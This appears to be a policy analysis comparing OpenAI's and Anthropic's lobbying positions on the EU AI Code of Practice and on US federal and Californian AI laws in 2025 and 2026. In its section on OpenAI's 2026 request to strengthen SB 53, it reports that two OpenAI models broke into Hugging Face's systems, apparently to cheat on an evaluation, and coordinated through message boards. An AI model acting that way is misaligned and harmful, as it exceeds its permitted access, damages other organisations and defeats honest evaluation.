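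Two of InfluenceMap's methods would also work well for AI. When it finds no evidence in a category, it marks the category "Not Scored" and shifts the weight to other evidence on the same subject, so a company's silence doesn't affect its score. It also keeps trade associations separate from their members, so a lobby group's letter isn't treated as a member's own statement. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Policy engagement* module is cruder. It scores a company's public support for or obstruction of climate policy, whether the company funds or sits on the board of associations with climate-negative positions, and whether it has a plan for dealing with them. These ties are easy to verify, but a board seat doesn't show the company's own position on a particular bill.

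InfluenceMap compares companies' positions with the findings of the UN's climate science panel or with proposals from governments committed to the Paris Agreement, but AI has no equivalent benchmark. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) that no single body is placed to form an expert consensus on AI. Government proposals can't fill the gap, because in 2025 the EU was implementing duties while the US federal government was looking for burdens to remove. Comparing a company's statements in one jurisdiction with its statements in another avoids the need for an agreed ideal policy, but it can't show whether the company's position was a good one.

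InfluenceMap also acknowledges that public sources miss private meetings and that its scores do not measure a company's effect on any particular decision. The six questions have the same limits. If a company submitted a mild letter but lobbied hard in private, the scores would reflect only the letter.

Computers can collect this material faster than people, but they are less reliable at judging it. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of automated text analysis, reports that systems tested on LobbyMap data scored between 31% and 57.3%, depending on the strictness of the measure. Those systems had to find the relevant page, identify the policy and classify the company's stance. One system in the survey scored around 90% on a narrower task, classifying stances on efforts to remedy climate change.

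*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) uses a language model to detect companies' public positions and Facebook posts to check for completeness. The researchers found Facebook pages for only 36.6% of the companies, so the check could not cover most of the sample. They also collected data on lobbying expenditure, which indicates how much effort a company made but not which side it took.

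Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on American AI policy. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. The study measures citations rather than positions, but its method of having people first mark up a small sample independently is worth copying. The four people who did this agreed completely on the type of each passage and substantially on where it began and ended. Judging whether a company supports a rule is harder than recognising a citation, but comparing seven companies on six questions in the EU and US requires only 84 judgements, so two people could score them all by hand and then compare their results.

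Political scientists have a more basic doubt about whether positions from different places are comparable at all. Woll (2005), in *Lobbying in a transatlantic comparison*, argues that institutions shape how companies lobby. The division of power in Washington rewards open bargaining between interests, while the European Commission needs consensus and gives better access to lobbyists who bring technical help. Woll recounts how American multinationals once flew a planeload of lawyers to Brussels to confront officials over a social directive, which resulted in a public-relations disaster. A company's polite European submission and combative American one may therefore reflect local custom more than a change of mind.

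Woll goes further and warns that companies' policy positions may depend on the process they are lobbying in. A firm that knows a proposal will pass in some form has reason to ask for amendments, though it might ask another legislature to reject the same proposal. The scores can show such a difference, but not the "true" preference behind it. Constantelos, in *Multilevel Lobbying*, examines whether groups that meet a veto at one level of government lobby harder at another. If they do, more lobbying in Washington may reflect setbacks in the states, and the number of letters a company sends is a poor measure of how strongly it holds a view.

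### Errors that distort the comparison

The easiest mistake to make with the Code is to read a company's choice about how to comply as a statement of the policy it wants. An analyst has made this mistake if the only evidence of the company's European position is that it signed, and the conflict with its US position disappears once the signature is treated as neutral. The analyst has then compared what the company did under one law with what it wanted from another.

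Reading silence as opposition shows up differently, as a score with no quotation or act to support it. The Future of Life Institute avoided this error in an earlier sheet on lobbying, compiled in 2025, by entering "no publicly available information found" for xAI on preemption and for Anthropic on the AI Act. The error can also make a company look more consistent. If Dunmore's silence on European fines were scored as −1, it would match the company's American score and create a false agreement. With the signature counted as support, the average gap would then fall from 1.2 to 1.0.

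A company that requests preemption may still support regulation, depending on what it would put in place of state law. Preemption moves the rules to another level of government if real federal duties replace the state ones, and otherwise removes them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that organisations calling for federal AI legislation in their Action Plan submissions wanted very different things. The American Bankers Association argued that common standards would build trust and stop companies from undercutting one another, whereas OpenAI proposed its voluntary partnership. The request for preemption belongs under the question about one rule-maker, and any proposed duties belong under the questions they concern.

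A company can oppose preemption and still prefer federal rules to state ones. In 2025, Anthropic opposed federal efforts to override state laws. Later that year, it endorsed SB 53 while saying that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index describes this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier stance. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic had objected to removing state rules before federal ones existed, so the wording alone does not prove a reversal.

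A change over time can look like a difference between places when all the statements from one place are earlier than all those from the other. Sorting the evidence by date can reveal this. The index's entries on how Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied over the AI Act concern 2022 and 2023, while its American entries run from 2024 to 2026. OpenAI's American record changed during that later period. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, either because its views had changed or because the Illinois bill had different requirements. Comparing only the 2026 endorsement with OpenAI's 2023 effort to weaken the AI Act would therefore not show that the company prefers regulation at home.

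Comparing statements made within a few weeks of each other is the best way to avoid mistaking a change over time for a difference between a company's EU and US positions. Companies made their Action Plan submissions about four months before their decisions on the Code, and the moratorium failed in between. If a company also commented on American legislation in the summer or autumn of 2025, that comment is a better match for its decision on the Code than its March letter.

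## OpenAI's signature in Europe and its requests in the United States

OpenAI was the first of the seven companies to announce that it would sign the Code. Between March and October 2025, it wrote twice to the White House and once to California's governor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the Senate. The letter to the governor is partly about the Code, so it is unusually easy to compare what OpenAI accepted in Europe with what it wanted in the United States.

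### Support for regulation, opposition to particular laws

By 2025 OpenAI had a history of calling for regulation while opposing specific laws. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, which Fortune (2025) credits with making him a global figure, Altman urged Congress to regulate AI. He was about to tour cities on six continents to talk to policymakers, Fortune (2023) reported. In London, he said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but he took the remark back within days. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the Act in the same period.

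OpenAI next opposed California's SB 1047, in 2024. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that OpenAI's letter criticised none of the bill's provisions and argued only that the matter belonged to Congress, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would. In 2025 OpenAI still argued that Congress should make the rules, but it showed much less of its earlier enthusiasm for having them.

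### The March submission to the White House

OpenAI answered the White House's request for ideas on 13 March 2025. Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, signed the 15-page submission, which covers preemption, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's use of AI.

Lehane (2025) proposed that companies share what they knew about their models with the federal government, and give it access where appropriate, in return for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, and companies would join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that joined would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and preemption of state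 rules on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

Many of the 781 bills had nothing to do with frontier models, and Lehane's only example of a rule to preempt was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. But he asked to preempt the kind of state law that most resembles the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and OpenAI proposed nothing mandatory to replace it. Lehane listed among the company's principles that developers should follow clear technical standards and be held accountable when they don't, but none of his proposals gave anyone the power to hold them accountable.

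The submission mentions Europe only as a warning. Lehane wrote that some state laws were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" and were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the cost of complying would fall on the American companies. He added that these laws might reduce the amount and quality of training data available to American entrepreneurs.

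Lehane criticized European copyright law in more detail, arguing that its opt-outs made access to data unpredictable, especially for new companies with small budgets. He warned that Britain was considering the same arrangement. He also argued that Chinese developers would use the data regardless, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

He then asked the US government to work to prevent "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". He did not name the countries, but he had just criticised the EU's and Britain's copyright rules. He also wanted officials to find out whether other countries were restricting American companies' access to data.

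Part of this list responds to the White House's invitation to name regulatory burdens, but OpenAI itself came up with the ideas of keeping federal oversight voluntary and resisting foreign copyright law.

### Altman's testimony in May

Altman's written statement for the Senate hearing on 8 May, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), was mainly about infrastructure, scientific uses of ChatGPT and the need for "democratic AI" to prevail. It contained no proposal for regulation. Altman gave his views on regulation in response to questions at the hearing.

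Altman gave his most quoted answer when Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU into a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied that it would be disastrous. In the summary that opens Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he instead calls it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires prior government approval for general-purpose models, since providers assess their own models. Altman could therefore condemn prior approval in May and sign the Code in July without contradicting himself.

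He did not correct Cruz's description of Europe, though, and he added to it. Asked what had gone wrong there, he told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI's new products often reached the EU late because of a "long process before a model can go out". The Act's duties for model providers had not yet taken effect, so they can't have caused those delays.

Altman's other answers were milder than the headline. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", though he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary independent evaluation, he called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. The other three witnesses said that NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards. Altman said "I don't think we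 need it", then added that it could be helpful. But he said fifty different sets of state rules would be "quite bad", and he wanted one light-touch federal framework.

Fortune contrasts this testimony with Altman's appeal for regulation two years earlier. He addressed US senators both times, so this change at least wasn't between Europe and the United States. In the meantime, Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and OpenAI had become a much larger business. Altman attributed the change to having learned more about how the world works.

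### The July announcement in Europe

On 11 July, the day after the Commission published the Code, OpenAI said it intended to sign if the EU's member states approved the text. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, is mostly about economic growth. In it, OpenAI launched a European version of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building data centres and other AI infrastructure with governments. The company had also applied to join consortiums for the EU's planned "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. It wanted to sell to the public sector, extend its work in Estonian schools and help governments raise funds for start-ups. It called the Code a "springboard" for this campaign.

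OpenAI said in the announcement that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe and that it was time to "flip the script". It asked for simple compliance rules for European start-ups. It also urged the EU to assess how its regulation might affect the supply of AI's raw materials, including energy and training data. The request about training data put more mildly the complaint about opt-outs that OpenAI had made to Washington in March, when it said Europe's copyright rules were repressing innovation.

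Near the end, the company wrote that it had always built models with transparency, accountability and safety in mind, that the Code reflected these principles, and that signing reinforced what it already did. As examples, it cited its Preparedness Framework (its policy for managing severe risks), the reports it publishes with major models, and its network of outside testers. It did not say that a law should require any of these.

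The announcement and the testimony differ most in how they present OpenAI for Countries. Altman told the Senate that partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's American infrastructure project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". Two months later the company described the programme's European branch as a way to build AI "of Europe, by Europe, and for Europe". A data centre in Europe could conceivably serve both aims, but someone who read only one description would not guess the other. This is one of the clearest cases in the 2025 record of an argument changing with its audience.

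OpenAI's stated reasons for signing were largely commercial, which is a further reason not to read its signature as support for the AI Act.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025, a month after that announcement and six weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom. The letter does not mention SB 53, which was then before the legislature, but no other pending California measure matches its contents.

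Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat frontier developers as "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or when they enter a safety-oriented agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, having said it would sign the Code and agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models' capabilities in areas that matter to national security.

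Lehane's main reason was that the Code already imposed requirements similar to those California was considering. He also argued that a state could not match the testing that national bodies can do with classified information, and that smaller developers should be exempt. He also returned to the subject of China, which he said would benefit if inconsistent standards slowed American companies, just as state rules might have slowed the aerospace industry during the Space Race. Lehane incorrectly wrote that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the Code "last week", when it had done so a month earlier.

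OpenAI (2025) published its own account of the letter the next day, for a national audience. In it, OpenAI reversed the letter's order, mentioning the federal agreement first and then the Code, as another framework "which we also signed". OpenAI made the same request of California, but now described it as aligning with national standards and, "by virtue of US leadership", with emerging global ones.

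The effect of OpenAI's request would have been considerable. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that the Code does not require full publication, which was the core of SB 53. The gap is wider for the federal agreement, because letting CAISI test a model for national-security risks doesn't oblige a company to publish a framework, follow it or report an incident to California.

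### The charge of inconsistency

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "very disingenuous" in comments that Transformer reported. OpenAI, he said, had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, so it could hardly claim to be defending federal leadership. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Set out in full, the charge has four premises:

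1. In March, OpenAI told the White House that state laws modelled on EU regulation burdened American companies and helped China.
2. In August, it told California that signing the EU's Code should count as obeying state law.
3. The Code is EU regulation in the relevant sense, because it spells out duties in the AI Act.
4. Nothing happened between March and August to turn European rules from a handicap into a model.

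It follows that OpenAI's opinion of European rules depended on whether they would add to its American obligations or subtract from them.

The first premise is true, but Lehane did not say which laws he meant. Colorado's 2024 statute, the best-known European-style AI law in the United States, resembled the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, not its chapter on general-purpose models. A company can dislike the high-risk rules and tolerate those on general-purpose models without being inconsistent. This defence is limited, because the only state measure Lehane named as a target for preemption was SB 1047, a bill about frontier models.

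The second premise is also true, and if anything it understates the request. Lehane asked California to accept a company's signature on the Code without proof that the company was following it. A signatory that ignored the Code in Europe would still have complied with Californian law until EU regulators noticed, and California could neither check for the breach nor punish it. A company could also, in principle, follow the Code only for the models it offered in Europe.

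The Code is voluntary, but it matters because a binding law stands behind it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by nomadsvagabonds, builds on this point by distinguishing harmonisation from substitution. The essay misquotes the letter, but the distinction still holds. Harmonising two sets of rules means aligning their definitions and paperwork while each authority keeps its power to enforce. Lehane asked for substitution, in which one set of rules replaces the other. California would have relied on a voluntary promise, with fewer means of enforcement than the EU had kept for itself.

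The fourth premise is the weakest. By August, the moratorium had failed and OpenAI had agreed to sign the Code. Once a company has agreed to meet a European standard, a US state that recognises the standard adds no compliance costs, but a state that copies it with variations does. This explains why the Code became useful to OpenAI, but not why the company should think better of European rules on their merits.

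### One demanding standard, without duplication

OpenAI's defenders have a better argument than the one in its letter. They say the company objected to having many versions of demanding rules, not to demanding rules as such. The Code requires more of a developer than SB 53 does in several respects, including independent evaluation and a duty to stop when a risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI was going to meet that standard for Europe anyway, a second set of forms for California would have cost money without making anyone safer. On this account, the March complaint about state laws copied from Europe is consistent with the August request to recognise the European original, because OpenAI was objecting to duplicate rules both times.

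OpenAI's later conduct somewhat supports this. In July 2026 the company described a single Frontier Governance Framework that shows how its safety practices match the Code and other emerging legal requirements. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents the new framework as an extension of the Preparedness Framework, as one would expect of a company trying to satisfy several regulators with one set of practices.

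But that reply addresses only half of the request. A company that wanted one demanding standard would have asked California to accept proof of compliance with the Code in place of equivalent state provisions, and to keep any provisions the Code lacked. Lehane's letter also proposed accepting a testing agreement with CAISI, which is much less demanding than the Code. A developer could have made that agreement and counted as compliant in California without signing anything in Europe or following any comprehensive standard.

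Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that worked on SB 53, made a similar objection after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's key requirements. He also accused the company of intimidation. In August, OpenAI had subpoenaed him and Encode in its lawsuit against Elon Musk and asked for his private communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that Encode had backed Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding. The dispute is little evidence of OpenAI's view of the bill, since the company had a lawsuit to pursue either way. However, its request for messages about SB 53 is hard to connect with a case about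 its corporate structure.

In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards that its own framework requires, Fortune (2026) reported. The allegation is unproven. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Had California adopted Lehane's proposal instead, OpenAI would have counted as compliant from the start, and the group would have had no state law to appeal to.

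### Back to the White House in October

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September without the deemed-compliance clause OpenAI wanted. Four weeks later the company wrote to the White House again, this time about regulatory barriers. Most of the 11-page submission is about electricity, and its main proposal is a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

Lehane (2025) asked the government to encourage companies to work with CAISI by offering them, with Congress's help, preemption of state laws on frontier model security and safety. He wrote that federal rules "should not outpace consensus-based standards", and that any rules should set objectives instead of prescribing methods, contain safe harbours for companies that follow recognised standards, and expire unless renewed. He accepted that states could experiment with policy on child safety, education and worker training. Some of the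 barriers he listed hinder safety work. For example, developers need legal cover to test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon or produce images of child abuse.

Lehane also suggested that CAISI should "guard against burdensome international regulations". The document does not mention the Code, which he had offered to California eleven weeks earlier as a framework that could replace state law.

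The three American documents nevertheless have the same structure.

| Date in 2025 | Addressee | What a developer would do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | White House | Join a voluntary federal partnership | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security |
| 11 August | Governor of California | Sign the Code, or make a safety agreement with a federal agency | Treatment as compliant with California's requirements |
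| 27 October | White House | Work voluntarily with CAISI | Preemption of state laws on frontier model security and safety |

Each time, OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with a body other than the state in exchange for relief from state law. Its American position was consistent in this respect, and Brundage's description of it was largely accurate. OpenAI included the Code in this offer only in its letter to California, whose Democratic governor might count a European framework in its favour. In two submissions to an administration that was hostile to European regulation, Lehane either criticised European rules or left the Code out. OpenAI's argument about Europe therefore varied with its audience, although its request stayed the same.

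### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that California should amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. The post, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, described these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

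The request described what two of OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face in July, apparently in search of information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff later disclosed at a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and the company paused some of its work on the model.

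The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, then asked the state to close the gap. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, reports that OpenAI cited "recent incidents" in the post as evidence that the law needed updating. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and The Next Web said it was unclear whether the amendments could pass in time.

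OpenAI followed the post with more support for state law. On 28 August its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), supported a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. On 9 September Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed SB 1119 and three other Californian bills, two on the independent bodies and auditors that assess AI systems and one on companies that synthesise DNA. Lehane described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws form a baseline that Congress can later adopt. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in its models' capabilities.

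He was less frank about SB 53, writing that OpenAI "has supported" it. According to The Next Web, the company backed the bill only after Newsom signed it, and had asked while it was pending to count as compliant by other means. Lehane had made a similar claim in 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin told Goldman that Lehane's claim was one of his reasons for going public. Calvin found the 2026 version "a little funny" but welcomed the request itself, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

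### What the change implies for 2025

OpenAI asked California to legislate on managing risk during development, which makes it harder to believe that avoiding duplication was a fixed principle. OpenAI was still a signatory of the Code, whose signatories already accept that they should do this. By the reasoning of the 2025 letter, California should have left the subject to Brussels or CAISI. Lehane's September post contains no request to treat signatories of the Code as compliant. He also wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

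OpenAI endorsed four bills in one day, which also counts against the view that it opposes state regulation under all circumstances. Brundage's suspicion may be a poor guide to 2026, even if it was right about 2025.

OpenAI still preferred federal rules. Lehane wanted Congress to act, and he said the company would rather have independent assessments required by federal law than by California. In 2025 OpenAI had proposed removing state rules while federal cooperation stayed voluntary, but in 2026 it proposed keeping state rules until mandatory federal ones existed. This was a substantive change, and OpenAI made it only after its models had broken into another company's systems. SB 53 was also in force by then, so OpenAI had less to gain by opposing the law.

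Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a less flattering explanation. He said stricter rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because it had already paid for safeguards that its competitors would now have to buy. OpenAI said the new controls had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Kimura acknowledged that the safeguards might still be necessary. His argument is weaker for small companies than he suggests, because SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane wanted federal rules to cover only a handful of laboratories. The argument is more convincing for large rivals that had not yet built the same controls.

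These explanations are hard to separate on the evidence, because the incidents changed OpenAI's view of the risk, its costs and its reputation at the same time. Whatever the reason, the new request brought OpenAI's American position closer to what it had accepted in Europe a year before.

### OpenAI on the six matched questions

The scores below use only documents from 2025, and OpenAI's published reasons for signing replace the neutral default wherever they bear on a question.

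| Question | EU score | US score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0 | −1 | Explained by law |
| Disclosure | blank | −1 | No evidence |
| Outside testing | +1 | +1 | Agreement |
| Copyright | 0 | −1 | Explained by law |
| Penalties | blank | −1 | No evidence |
| One rule-maker | +1 | +1 | Agreement |

The safety framework is the hardest item to score. In Europe, OpenAI praised safety frameworks and pointed to its own, but it did not say that the law should require one. Article 55 already required one, so OpenAI's signature is compatible with its preference for voluntary arrangements in the United States. A reader who takes the praise as support for the legal duty would score Europe +1 and record a conflict.

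The American score on disclosure reflects Lehane's request for an exemption from all of California's requirements, the most important of which was publication. In Europe, OpenAI promoted the reports it publishes voluntarily but took no position on compulsory publication. It asked for protection from liability in the United States and did not discuss fines in its European announcement.

OpenAI consistently presented external testing as part of its work in Europe and the United States, but in the United States it wanted such testing to remain voluntary. It also asked Washington for one national framework and Brussels for harmonised rules and a unified strategy.

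The legal difference between opt-outs and fair use explains the two copyright scores. It doesn't explain OpenAI's request that Washington resist foreign copyright regimes, because that request concerns the European rule itself. But a company can obey a rule while lobbying against it, and OpenAI's remarks to both audiences tended toward the same position.

The four scored pairs have gaps of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the average gap is 0.5. If the signature counted as full support for safety frameworks and opt-outs, the gaps would be 2, 0, 2 and 0, and the average would be 1.0.

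The deemed-compliance letter hardly affects these figures, because the six questions cover what a company wanted, not what it said about Europe to get it. The changes in 2026 would affect them more. OpenAI told Europeans that July that it had "endorsed" the Code, and by September it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Scoring those statements would move the safety framework to agreement, with +1 on both sides.

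## Anthropic's signature in Europe and its requests in the United States

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025, ten days after OpenAI, that it would sign the Code. OpenAI had presented its signature mainly as part of a commercial campaign in Europe, whereas Anthropic approved of the obligation itself. Two days after its announcement, Anthropic asked the US government for a similar legal duty, so its European and American statements are unusually close together.

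### The July statement on the Code

Anthropic wrote that the industry needed "robust transparency frameworks" that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and reduce risks. It said the Code established this baseline through "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks" covering catastrophic risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, not from the Code, which is voluntary. Still, Anthropic's approval of the duty in its own words is better evidence of its view than its signature.

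In much of the statement, Anthropic argued for flexibility, on the grounds that companies were still working out how to assess systemic risks and that different risks needed different methods. It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and which it had revised several times in under two years. As an example, it cited a recent update that removed some attacks by insiders from the scope of its security standard. Anthropic had made that change about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied the standard, and a regulator could also cite the change as a reason for fixed rules.

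Anthropic also wanted "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum" to establish common safety practices and evaluation standards. The Forum is only loosely a third party, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. Anthropic therefore supported requiring a framework while leaving much of its content to industry, as the Code does.

### The March submission to the White House

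On 6 March, a week before OpenAI, Anthropic answered the White House's request for ideas. In its ten-page submission, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and argued that the government should prepare for them. Its requests would remove some rules and add others.

| Request | Effect on regulation | Who would bear or gain from it |
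|---|---|---|
| Preserve the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests | More government capacity, but no new duty on developers | The government pays |
| Require testing if there is evidence of critical national security risks | A new duty, on a condition | Frontier developers, including Anthropic |
| Tighten export controls on chips and restrict exports of some model weights | New rules | Chip sellers, foreign buyers and companies that publish their models |
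| Write security standards for AI computing clusters and reward their use through procurement | New standards, binding mainly on government suppliers | Developers that sell to the government |
| Speed up permits for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Deregulatory | Developers and energy companies |
| Remove obstacles to federal purchases of AI | Deregulatory | AI vendors, including Anthropic |
| Collect more data on AI's economic effects | More government surveys, but no new duty on developers | The government pays |

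Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic should be required" to test for them, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. In the next sentence, it reported that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic did not explain why this finding was not enough evidence to require testing, or who would decide when there was enough.

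It was also cautious about disclosure, asking the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models.

Anthropic's requests for new rules were specific, but most would have burdened other companies more than Anthropic itself. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and a lower limit on the number of advanced chips that many countries could order without a licence. Anthropic doesn't sell chips or, unlike Meta, publish its models' weights. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) notes that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

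Anthropic did not ask for preemption, although the White House had invited companies to name burdensome requirements and OpenAI made preemption one of its main requests. Anthropic also did not mention copyright.

### The moratorium and the finished Action Plan

In June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban on state regulation "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* article. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he found the motives behind it "understandable", since it aimed to prevent a patchwork of inconsistent laws. He objected that Congress had no plan to replace the state rules. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz, and warned that a ban without one would be "the worst of both worlds".

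The White House published its Action Plan on 23 July, and Anthropic responded the same day. It praised the plan's measures on energy permits, federal procurement and CAISI, but said it did too little on transparency. It called for basic requirements "such as public reporting on safety testing and capability assessments", ideally through a single national standard. Anthropic said it would continue to oppose attempts to stop states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. It also criticised the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China.

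These documents show that, contrary to the Future of Life Institute's reading, Anthropic had not changed its mind by September, when it endorsed SB 53 but said it preferred federal rules. All year, it preferred federal rules but opposed removing state rules before federal ones existed. Amodei asked for a federal standard in June, in the same article in which he opposed the moratorium, and the company repeated both points in July.

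### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic's record on state bills is less clear-cut. In July 2024 it told Senator Wiener that it would support SB 1047 only if he amended the bill. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing particular safety practices before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans, with the quality of a plan affecting the developer's liability if a catastrophe followed. It also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

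Wiener conceded much of this in August. He removed the new agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before harm occurred, unless there was an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. He did not endorse the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

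Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while the legislature was still considering it. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047.

Legislators had also softened SB 53 by the time they voted on it. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Another amendment replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state. Anthropic counted those summaries among the bill's achievements.

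The complaint about prescriptive mandates is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's praise for the Code. Both texts let developers write their own safety plans, but they also call for outside scrutiny and bar developers from going ahead when a risk is too high. Yet Anthropic called the Code an example of "flexible safety standards".

Unlike the Code, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Code also gives developers more room to justify their own methods. In addition, the AI Act already bound Anthropic in 2025, whereas SB 1047 had still been a bill that Anthropic could help rewrite. That explains why Anthropic signed the Code, but not why the company praised it.

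In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave another reason for the company's caution. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore concluded that transparency was the right approach at the time, and it supported transparency laws in 2025. By this reasoning, the Code's testing requirements also came too early, yet Anthropic welcomed them.

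### One position in two vocabularies

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that Anthropic's submission the following month used the word "safety" only in relation to the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had presented AI's risks as matters of national security, which the article compared to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter.

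Anthropic raised the risk of biological weapons in both the United States and Europe, but presented it differently. It told the White House that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of its questions about making such weapons, even when the questions were clearly malicious. It concluded that the government must be able to test foreign and domestic models quickly. In Europe, it listed biological weapons among the catastrophic risks that developers should assess, and mentioned neither China nor national security.

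The July response to the Action Plan helps to separate the effect of the audience from that of the date.

| | Washington, 6 March | Europe, 21 July | Washington, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic described the danger | A threat to national security | Catastrophic and systemic risk | Both |
| What it wanted on disclosure | Government encouragement | Mandatory frameworks and public visibility | Public reporting requirements |
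| What the country or region would gain | Dominance over China | Innovation and competitiveness | Leadership over China |

In the first two rows, Anthropic's July position in Washington was closer to what it had told Europeans two days earlier than to its March submission to Washington, so the audience alone can't explain the differences. The March document answered an invitation to name burdens. By July the moratorium had failed and the White House had published its plan, so Anthropic had less reason to be tactful. Its references to American dominance did depend on the audience, appearing in both Washington documents but not in the European one.

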